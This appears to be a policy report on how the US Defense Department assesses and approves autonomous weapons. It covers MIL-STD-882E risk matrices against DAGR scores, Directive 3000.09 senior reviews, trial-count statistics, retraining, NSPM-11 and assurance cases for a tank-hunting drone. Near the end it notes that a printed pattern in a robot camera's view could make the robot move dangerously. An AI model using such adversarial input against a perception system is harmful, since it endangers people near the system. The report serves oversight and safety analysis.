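Weapons engineers have used another scale for harm since well before DAGR. It is set out in the Department of Defense standard *System Safety*, whose current edition is MIL-STD-882E (2012). The core requirements are mandatory when a contract calls for the standard.

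The standard has fixed definitions of severity. A "catastrophic" mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. The next two categories are "critical" and "marginal". A "negligible" mishap could cause an injury that costs no working days, or a loss of less than $100,000. Probability has five levels, from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A sixth, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist, and training or warnings cannot qualify a hazard for it. Each level has one description for a single item over its life and another for a whole fleet, so the standard at least partly defines the exposure over which probability is judged.

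Engineers using this standard look up a hazard's severity and probability in a matrix to get a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low, rather than adding scores. A hazard that could kill someone is rated at least Medium unless the engineers eliminate it. An official of the right rank must accept the risk before the programme exposes anyone to it, and a representative of the users must formally agree to High and Serious risks.

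Programmes that use numbers for their probability levels have to document them. Arnold's numbers, which it wrote for test facilities and not for weapons, make a comparison possible if one engagement counts as one cycle:

| Chance of a fatal error per engagement | DAGR band and score | Arnold's probability level | Risk level in the 882E matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | Very unlikely, 4 | Frequent | High |
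| 1 in 20 | Very unlikely, 4 | Probable | High |
| 1 in 100 | Very unlikely, 4 | Occasional | High |
| 1 in 10,000 | Very unlikely, 4 | Remote | Serious |
| 1 in 5 million | Very unlikely, 4 | Improbable | Medium |

DAGR's lowest band therefore covers part of every probability level in Arnold's table, including "frequent". The attack drone that errs once in a hundred engagements is a High risk in the older matrix. DAGR's score also does not reflect most of the safety work that matters in a weapon. The score would not change if engineers cut the chance of a fatal error from 1 in 6 to 1 in 5 million, but it would halve if they cut it from 21 to 20 per cent.

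The two methods also differ in how far an operator's check can lower the assessed risk. Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. An analyst there who relies on a person as a main safeguard can rate the probability of a mishap no lower than "occasional", so a potentially fatal hazard would still be rated High in the 882E matrix. A team using DAGR could add an operator's approval, change its rating of a wrong strike from likely to very unlikely, and so reduce the score from 12 to 4. The difference matters for decision-support software, where the operator's approval is often the main safeguard.

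Arnold's analysts also learn that a step down in severity on the matrix is not worth the same as a step down in probability, so they should not normally claim both at once. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, goes further and proposes using the effectiveness of the safeguards in place of probability. It builds on a technique in which engineers look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, such as releasing a weapon after the operator has lost sight of the target, and work out how each could come about. Arnold recommends considering the same technique for software hazards.

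### Civilian harm and a newer edition

MIL-STD-882E (2012) defines a mishap as unintentional death, injury or damage, so a weapon's intended effect on the enemy is not a mishap. A strike on a misidentified lorry is harder to classify, because the crew meant to destroy the lorry but not to kill a farmer.

The Pentagon partly settled this in September 2023, when it issued Change 1 to the standard. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the change added a definition of civilian harm and included civilian-harm requirements among those a programme should identify and write into its specifications. In its action plan on civilian harm, the Pentagon had asked for design features such as a way to abort an attack after launch and an adjustable explosive yield. Hales lists no change to the severity or probability tables.

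A full revision may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that technical specialists had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition, 882F, in stages if the Pentagon's standards council approved. Arnold's instruction of May 2026 still refers to 882E with Change 1, so 882F had probably not come out by then.

The working group of Pentagon safety engineers behind these changes had also looked for a civilian replacement for the standard, because US law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where that is lawful and practical. Only one of the 31 candidates it identified looked viable, and the group rejected that one in December 2022. Hales gives several reasons, including that it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before a programme exposed people to a hazard. Eleven months later the CDAO, the Pentagon's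 AI office, released DAGR, in which both the matrix and the approval are optional. This is partly because the Pentagon was using DAGR as a guide and not as a replacement for the standard.

### When nobody knows the probability

For software, the authors of MIL-STD-882E did not rely on probability alone. A valve has a failure history, but a program written for one system does not, and the Department of Defense called the probability of a single software function failing "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers consider instead how severe the mishap could be and how much control the software has. There are five software control categories:

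- Autonomous: the software controls hardware that could cause harm, and nobody and nothing can step in to prevent the mishap.
- Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in, or a display tells an operator to take a set action at once.
- Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another system must complete the command, or the software supplies critical information, and there are several independent safeguards for each hazard.
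- Influential: the software informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid a mishap.
- No safety impact.

The safety standard's terms do not match those in Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a drone that picks and attacks its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if an operator can call it off. Under the safety standard, the same drone's software could be "semi-autonomous" if an independent abort system had enough time to work. The recognition aid on a surveillance drone might count as "redundant fault tolerant" if analysts independently confirmed each target before a strike. The case for that category would be weak if they approved every target the aid marked without looking.

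The category and the severity together determine how much checking the software needs. If it could cause a death and is autonomous or semi-autonomous, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If they leave any of this undone, the programme must record the software's contribution to the system's risk as High. The manager then either pays for the missing work or asks an official to accept a High risk. Incomplete checking therefore leads to a high risk rating, whereas in DAGR a team that has tested nothing can still record a likelihood of "very unlikely".

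This older approach has gaps for machine learning. Engineers can learn little from a recognition model's code about when it will confuse a tractor with a tank. The 2012 text has no guidance on training images, while DAGR puts data first. A weapons team would find both useful.

Civil industry uses a scale based on how often safety functions may fail. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, engineers give each safety function, such as stopping a factory press when someone reaches into it, one of four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a function that works only on demand may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. At level 4, the range is once in 10,000 to once in 100,000. For functions that run continuously, the limits are set in dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 allows one every 100 million to one billion hours.

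These figures always come with a unit, which DAGR's percentages lack. The nearest equivalent on the attack drone might be its abort link. A link that failed once in every 50 attempts to call off an attack would be at level 1, the lowest, but DAGR would class the failure as very unlikely. A learned recognition model probably could not meet the higher levels, partly because showing such low failure rates takes a very large number of trials.

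Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, engineers separately rate how severe a hazard is, how often people are exposed to it, and how well a driver could control it. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how to apply that standard to military systems, on the grounds that MIL-STD-882 has little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk.

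### The Pentagon's reply

The Department of Defense never claimed that a DAGR score could clear a weapon for use. It wrote that the guide's questions are not "go/no-go criteria" and do not amount to an authority to operate, the formal permission to run a system. DAGR is voluntary and does not override any regulation. It also leaves the definitions and thresholds to the decision maker, who can count any civilian death as extreme and set the exposure at a year of fighting. The score then serves mainly to prompt discussion. If two specialists disagree about whether a risk is likely or unlikely, they have at least both identified it. Early in a project, the data may not support anything finer than four bands, and four may be enough for office or logistics software.

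That defends the questions better than it defends the arithmetic. A busy team can take a low score as a reason to stop talking. The Department also says that a team whose system misses the thresholds is supposed to escalate the decision to field it. If the sample rule's impossible condition were removed, the scores for the drone with seven potential disasters would not require the team to escalate that decision to a more senior official. Critics who believe that commercial AI has lowered the armed forces' standard of acceptable risk could reasonably point to a band that treats a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe as very unlikely.

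Some of these faults would be easy to repair. Assessors could state an exposure period with every probability, split the lowest band into several, and leave deaths out of the calculations. The CDAO originally planned to develop DAGR into a full military risk framework with NIST during the 2024 financial year. The toolkit's later mapping to MIL-STD-882E could help a team refer physical hazards to safety engineers. It could not convert the scores, because a DAGR score of 4 for a potentially fatal error might be a Medium, Serious or High risk in the older standard's matrix.

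## What must an autonomous weapon pass before it is fielded?

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 sets the rules for autonomous weapons, and a DAGR score does not authorize anyone to field one. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The 2023 version sets design and testing rules for weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, and some of these weapons also need two rounds of approval by three of the department's most senior officials. It does not prohibit any type of weapon.

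### Which weapons need senior review

A drone that circles until it detects a tank and then dives on it without an operator's command needs this review because it selects its own target. A different target or purpose can exempt a weapon from the review or put it outside the directive.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes | It selects its own targets |
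| Missile that an operator fires at a chosen column of tanks | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it | No | It is a supervised defence of a crewed ship against objects |
| The same gun on an uncrewed vessel on deployment | No | A separate exemption covers supervised defence of such vessels |
| Gun that picks out and fires at soldiers storming a base | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people |
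| Jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars by itself | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and its targets are equipment |
| Surveillance drone with a recognition aid | Outside the directive | It is unarmed |

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand. The defensive exemptions presumably exist because a crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to approve each shot, and because the missiles it shoots at carry no people.

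Weapons exempt from the senior review must still go through testing and legal review. The directive also requires procurement rules to make each programme record why its weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. A drone with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the senior review unless its autonomous mode falls under one of the other exemptions.

### The two reviews

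The drone's sponsor, such as the Army, sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the design before formal development begins, which for a major programme means Milestone B. The drone needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. "Fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use, but not tests, exercises or experiments.

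| Subject | What officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
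| Failures | The design reduces their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in setting, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have training, a clear display and procedures for switching functions on and off |
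| AI ethics | Plans exist to ensure consistency with the principles and the RAI pathway | Deployment and use "will be consistent" with them |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

Only the first review lists the risk to people and objects that are not targets as a separate item. In the second, officials would have to look for it under testing, safety and the law of war. This may be a matter of drafting, but it is an odd omission just before a weapon goes into service.

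The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate levels of human judgment" precisely. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. An operator doesn't have to control the weapon continuously. For the tank-hunting drone, the judgement might be a commander's decision to launch it over a valley where the only tracked vehicles are enemy armour.

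The directive sets no figure for safety either. In its glossary, to "minimize" failures means to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability is among the research priorities that the research chief oversees. Officials reviewing a drone that misidentifies one target in a hundred therefore have no number in the directive to compare that rate with.

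A working group supports the three approvers. Its members come from the offices of all three under secretaries, the general counsel, the CDAO, DOT&E and the Joint Staff, and each must be a federal employee or an active-duty service member. The group can also advise a service on whether a weapon needs the review. Neither DOT&E nor the CDAO has to sign the approval, so a test director who thought the evidence weak could argue against fielding but could not veto it.

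In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The waiver clause covers the senior reviews but not the separate section on testing, so an urgently needed drone could be fielded without the three approvals but would still, on paper, have to be tested. The clause does not define urgency, set a time limit or require public disclosure.

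### Where the civilian framework enters

The directive reproduces the Pentagon's five ethical principles in full. Any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be consistent with these principles and with the 2022 RAI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, and so must commanders' use of the weapon.

These paragraphs indirectly bring a civilian-derived framework into weapons policy. The directive refers to the pathway, whose results the RAI Toolkit was meant to hold, and the CDAO drew on NIST and IEEE when it built the toolkit ten months after the directive came out. The directive itself does not mention NIST or IEEE 7000, but it does name MIL-STD-882E as a basis for system safety.

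The directive requires the CDAO and the research chief to jointly write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles and the pathway, so that a tester can check whether a weapon is, for example, "governable". For the tank-hunting drone, one such requirement might be that it breaks off its dive within half a second of an abort command in 999 attempts out of 1,000. The research chief separately oversees testable requirements for all the non-AI parts of a weapon.

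However, the final check on the ethical principles is rather weak. Before fielding, officials must verify that human judgement has "been demonstrated", but only that the weapon's use "will be consistent" with the principles. The directive doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. A completed SHIELD assessment could help, but a programme may also make its case in another way.

### Developmental and operational tests

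The testing section applies to every weapon the directive covers, however the Pentagon buys it and whether or not DOT&E oversees the programme. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which can appear when parts that each work correctly interact. For example, two drones might each avoid the area the other is searching and leave a strip between them that neither covers.

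The research chief oversees the standards for developmental testing. On an instrumented range, engineers might park tanks, lorries and tractors at known distances, fly the drone over them and change the software whenever it chooses wrongly. They pick conditions that will help them find where the design fails.

In the operational test, soldiers would launch the drone while other soldiers played the enemy with netting, decoys and jammers. A drone that did well on the engineers' range could still attack a decoy, such as a plywood tank with a heater inside it. DOT&E oversees the standards for this stage and approves the operational test plans of major programmes and of others on its oversight list.

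AI complicates the sequence because a recognition model can pass tests by itself but fail as part of a weapon. The CDAO's test and evaluation strategy frameworks therefore divide the work into four parts: the model, its integration into a system, the system together with its human users, and operational use. For the drone, testers would first measure recognition on stored images. They would then run the model on the aircraft's own computer, where vibration and a cheap camera may spoil the images, and check whether crews understand the display. The flight against an opposing force would come last.

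The Pentagon issued more detailed guidance after the directive. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a guidebook published in February 2025 covers developmental testing of AI-enabled systems.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the drone has an unknown probability *p* of attacking the wrong thing in any one trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent, so the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run is the *p* that solves

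(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
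| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

If a programme can afford 30 full attack runs and all of them succeed, the results show only that the failure rate is probably below 10 per cent. A drone that fails in one attack in a hundred would pass such a test about 74 per cent of the time. The table's figures also apply only when there are no failures. With one failure, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and testers need about 4,700 trials to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

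Even that claim gives limited assurance for a weapon in wide use. If the true misidentification rate is 1 in 1,000 engagements, a campaign of 500 engagements has a 39 per cent chance of at least one misidentification.

Assuming that trials are independent usually makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose testers fly 30 trials a day for 100 days. If light and weather decide the result, so that all flights on a given day succeed or fail together, the 3,000 flights count as only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per cent. The mixture of conditions matters too. If testers divide 3,000 clean trials equally among ten combinations of terrain and weather, they have 300 in each. If the war is then fought in only one of those combinations, the evidence supports an upper bound of 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000.

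Testers can reduce the number of trials needed by studying components separately, concentrating on the hardest cases, or recording how close the drone came to a wrong decision as well as whether it made one. The rule of three assumes no knowledge of how the weapon works inside, so engineers who understand how a part fails can manage with fewer trials. They often have that understanding of a fuze but mostly lack it for a learned recognition model.

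Testers can run millions of trials in simulation, and the directive calls for modelling and other automated tools "whenever feasible" when engineers change a weapon's software. Simulated trials are evidence about the real drone only to the extent that the simulator matches the real world, and testers have to establish that match with real flights. For example, if the programmers left out the glare of sun on snow, no number of simulated runs will reveal that the camera fails in it.

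### What retraining does to the evidence

Suppose the drone has completed 3,000 clean trials, and soldiers then find that it overlooks tanks under a new type of netting. Engineers retrain the recognition model on pictures of the netting. The retrained model may make different mistakes, and all 3,000 trials tested the old one, so strictly the count goes back to zero. After 300 clean trials, the new model's bound is 1 per cent, ten times the old model's, even if the new model is better.

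After a drone's model is retrained, the old trial evidence about its airframe, warhead and abort link still applies, because those parts have not changed. Engineers can also replay images recorded in the old trials to check that the new model still handles them, which takes hours, while new flights take weeks. But a recording can't show where the drone would have flown after a different decision. And once engineers have used the recordings to choose between retrained models, passing that check is no longer independent evidence that the chosen model works.

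The directive requires "appropriate" V&V and T&E for any change after the initial operational test, to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. It has more specific rules for operating states. Under DOT&E's direction, a new or revised state gets its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The drone's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and aborting. Retraining could change which objects the drone takes for tanks without changing these states or the permitted moves between them. How much testing is "appropriate" after such retraining is a matter of judgement.

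The same text also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, and officials must see this confirmed before the weapon is fielded. Speed matters because an enemy who learns that netting works will use it widely. But at 50 flights a day, 3,000 trials take two months, and the enemy may have changed the netting by then.

Retraining requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, settings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon. Each update is compared with the version officials approved rather than the previous one. A series of small updates could therefore add up to a substantial change, but this will be noticed only if someone tracks all the changes since approval.

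### Is targeting software a weapon?

The directive applies only to weapon systems. The Pentagon has generally not treated software that finds and ranks targets for people as a weapon system, even when a strike follows. The main example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, made it a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's plans.

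In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue for a wider scope. The directive's definition depends on what a system does, not on whether it flies, yet people still apply it to the drone or missile and overlook the software that gathers sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones. Bondar and Mande expect such software to soon select and engage targets without an operator. If the rules cover only the munition, they argue, the software that makes the lethal decision will be outside the system of assurance and accountability.

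Bondar and Mande draw their evidence mostly from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, connected by its Delta software. A single small attack drone can need three to six people, which creates strong pressure to let software do more of the work. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to experiment with autonomy now, and to own a common layer of software that can direct drones from any maker.

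Their proposal contains two tests, and whether the directive would cover Maven depends on which one the Pentagon used. Under the narrower test, an agent is an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Maven would fall outside this as long as a person has to approve each strike and the software can't launch one. Under the broader test, the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would probably include Maven as it is now, along with much intelligence and logistics software. CSIS describes Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting that was not built to direct thousands of drones in real time.

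Even if the broader test were adopted and Maven counted as a weapon system, it would probably be a semi-autonomous one, exempt from review by the three senior officials. The directive's examples of semi-autonomous functions include cueing potential targets to operators and prioritising targets that operators have selected, provided the operators still decide which targets to engage. Maven would still have to meet the rules on realistic testing, legal review, system safety and displays that trained operators can understand. These would be substantial gains for software that people already use to prepare strikes.

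The exemption assumes that the operator really decides. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported concern about this assumption from a hearing in Washington in September. An operator who has four seconds for each target formally makes the decision but has very little chance to make it well. Neither the present definition nor the CSIS proposal sets a minimum time for the decision.

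In a more cautious Just Security article, Noah Tan thinks the existing categories can survive if the Pentagon makes their boundaries clearer. One unclear boundary is what counts as the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, because the commander chose the formation but the drones would be deciding which tanks had belonged to it.

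The directive is somewhat clearer about broad categories than Tan suggests. Under its glossary, neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank counts as a specific target group. But the directive has no rule on how long a group remains the same group or how far apart its members can move. A time limit and a maximum search area for each approved group would settle many of the unclear cases.

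Tan also points to weapons that could act alone but that forces use as semi-autonomous ones. Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision on each target. Such a drone fits both of the directive's definitions if they are read literally, because a weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected. The exemption depends on the intended use. Commanders need fresh approval to use or modify an exempt weapon beyond its exemption, but a software setting could be all that prevents them from doing so without it.

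Tan's repairs would do more than the CSIS redefinition for the tank-hunting drone, because the drone is already clearly a weapon and the hard questions are about its limits. The redefinition would do more for Maven. Tan accepts that the categories have no clear place for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, and would like the update to add one, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

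### The missing update

President Trump ordered the update on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year after that. Public coverage up to early December seems to contain no new directive and no report of one, so the contents of any revision are unknown. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it.

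The memorandum does show which ideas the revision has to fit. AI in national security must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and NSPM-11 defines each term:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".
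- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action.

Clean trials can support a claim of reliability because the conditions are specified. Robustness is much harder to test because nobody can list every condition the designer did not intend. The Pentagon's 2020 principle was less demanding because it limited testing to a system's "explicit, well-defined uses". Steerability makes sense for a language model that takes instructions, but it is less clear what a tester would measure on a drone that recognises tanks.

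NSPM-11 does not mention the five ethical principles or the RAI pathway. It overlaps with them on reliability and control, and it holds commanders accountable for lawful use. But its assurance terms include nothing like "traceable", and it forbids "ideological bias" where the principles refer to unintended bias. Departments must bring their policies into line with the memorandum. If the Pentagon took that as a reason to delete the paragraphs on ethics from the directive, the rules for weapons would no longer include the civilian-derived framework but would still include MIL-STD-882E.

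The president also ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for the test, evaluation, verification and validation of AI to the White House for review within 120 days, by 3 October. They had the same deadline for a joint strategy on AI risk management and assurance, which will set baseline security practices. A separate plan for computing resources was to include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Such a range could help with the trial count, because programmes could share targets, instruments and recorded data. The test methods may not all become public, since NSPM-11 provides for classified versions and for publication only "where appropriate".

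### The rules in Congress

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can change it. Congress considered making much of it law through the annual defence bill. Congress had already used the previous year's act to require a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a research institute on AI and law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026, five days after NSPM-11. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for verification and validation and for test and evaluation. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two-thirds, would have to ensure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries.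 The committee largely followed a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and its Republican majority accepted the text. While adding these requirements, the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Several of the rules go beyond the directive. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, from which testers could over time learn far more than from a few dozen flights on a range. AI would be barred from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee left out a proposed ban on using AI to target one.

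The draft would also require that people can supervise a system and intervene or stop it. That could be difficult for a drone built to keep searching for targets after the enemy has jammed its radio. A drone that shut down automatically on losing contact would comply if the shutdown counted as intervention, but an enemy could then stop it with a jammer. The directive requires supervision only in some exempt categories, and allows a fully autonomous weapon to operate without it if the senior officials approve.

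The committee also wanted a robotics and autonomous systems command, and the Pentagon has since started to build something similar on its own. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the guidance for a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

In December it was still unclear whether the Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons would become law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate text was still the committee's. A later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a print date of 8 December and appears to be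 the compromise between the chambers, but it was not yet law. Its title on research and testing has sections on DOT and E's deputy directors, regional test hubs and an alternative test route for selected programmes, but no heading that matches the autonomous weapons rules. They could still be in a later title, where Congress often puts general defence policy.

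## How is evidence turned into a case for fielding an autonomous system?

The officials who review an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 receive flight-test reports, hazard analyses, legal opinions and perhaps a completed SHIELD assessment. An assurance case organises this material into a written argument for a claim about the weapon, so that a reader can see which document supports which point. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

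The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* explains that large systems need a structured case because the evidence is so varied, covering both how engineers developed the system and the finished product. Under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), British projects deliver any applicable safety case reports at the approval points of a purchase. In the United States, a Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems (2025) lists assurance case arguments among its practices.

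### A small case for a drone

The tank-hunting drone must keep its attacks within an intended area. Directive 3000.09 lists this requirement as a separate item only in the review before development, so a written case that stays with the weapon would help officials check it again before fielding. The case's top claim might be that the drone will not attack anything outside the area its commander has set. The engineers divide this claim into three subclaims (the details here are invented).

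| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The drone knows its position to within 30 metres | Flights tracked by the test range's radar, some of them under jamming | An enemy transmitter imitates satellite signals, and the drone calculates a wrong position |
| The drone holds the boundary that the commander approved | Inspection of the loading software, and trials in which crews enter and check boundaries | The commander moves the boundary after launch, while the radio link is down |
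| The drone turns back before it crosses the boundary | Calculated turning distance, simulation, and flights straight at the boundary | A strong wind carries the drone across during the turn |

The argument is that if a drone attacks by diving on its target and never leaves a set area, it can't hit a vehicle outside that area. A sceptical reader would notice that fragments from its warhead can. More flights would not have corrected this flaw in the reasoning. The engineers have to set the drone's boundary inside the commander's by at least the distance the fragments travel.

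A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. A calculation showing that wind will push the drone over the line would rebut the third subclaim. If all the test flights took place on calm days, that would undercut the subclaim, because the flights don't show whether wind would push the drone over the line.

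In still air, an aircraft flying at speed *V* and banked at an angle φ turns in a circle of radius *V*²/(*g* tan φ), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is 147 metres. A drone that starts its turn 200 metres from the boundary therefore has 53 metres to spare, which covers the 30-metre position error. With a wind of 15 metres per second behind it, the drone travels 223 metres forward before it starts to move back, so it crosses the boundary even with no position error.

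The team could start the turn at 260 metres or forbid launches in strong wind, and then fly in wind to check the calculation. That would answer the defeater, and the team would record both the problem and the answer in the case.

### The Pentagon's 2025 framework

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for building such cases across the Pentagon. Five of its seven authors worked at the CDAO, one at MITRE and one at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Every case in this process has the same top claim, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, within its defined scope and throughout its life.

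In the first phase, a team describes the mission, the system, its AI components and how people might misuse it. The team then divides the top claim into subclaims and decides what evidence each needs and how reviewers will accept that evidence. It records these decisions in an assurance plan, along with the procedures for monitoring the system in service.

In the second phase, the team plans a test or analysis, carries it out, studies the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. Reviewers examine the case as it grows, and the team repeats these steps until the people named in the plan accept the top claim.

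The third phase lasts as long as the system is in service. The team watches for changes in performance and data, controls which version each unit uses, investigates incidents, and reassesses the system at regular intervals and after major changes. Retraining counts as a modification, so a drone model retrained to recognise tanks under new netting would have to go through the plan's change procedures.

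Kapusta and colleagues connect civilian and military practice mainly through definitions. They take "AI system" from the NIST AI RMF, and "hazard", "mishap" and "risk" from MIL-STD-882E. But they replace the military standard's list of deaths, injuries and losses with the single word "harm", which covers any undesirable effect on people, property, the environment, society or the mission. This definition clearly includes a farmer killed in a deliberate strike on a misidentified lorry, which the standard's word "unintentional" left in doubt. It also includes the harm to the mission when the drone fails to find a tank. One case can therefore cover both safety and performance, but the framework has no scale for comparing such different harms.

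The link to Directive 3000.09 is much weaker. The directive appears among the paper's keywords and once in the text, as an example of the rules that ethics and legal offices refer to. Kapusta and colleagues do not match the items in the two senior reviews to claims in a case, so a programme would have to do this itself, as in the drone example.

They do expect programmes to reuse the documents that safety engineers, testers and security staff already produce. They want these combined in a single case because separate reviews can miss a hazard that crosses between them. A safety board may approve a robot's mechanical parts while security testers look for familiar software faults. Both may fail to check whether a printed pattern in view of the robot's camera could make the robot move dangerously. A single case makes this gap easier to see because somebody has to write down why the robot will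 not hit people.

The paper reports no trial on a real programme, so the promise that clearer requirements will speed up fielding remains untested. Kapusta and colleagues conclude that practical use would need more detail on the steps and on how they fit existing policy. GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* had earlier reported that the CDAO planned to build an AI assurance test case, but the 2025 paper contains no results from one.

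The framework also sets no acceptable level of risk. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. The developers set up the procedure for stakeholders to express that confidence. A programme could therefore make acceptance easier by choosing stakeholders who already want the system. The U.S. Congress may have partly filled this gap for AI models. Its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* requires a Pentagon team to identify suitable levels of assessment according to the risk of each use.

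### The conditions in which a system may act

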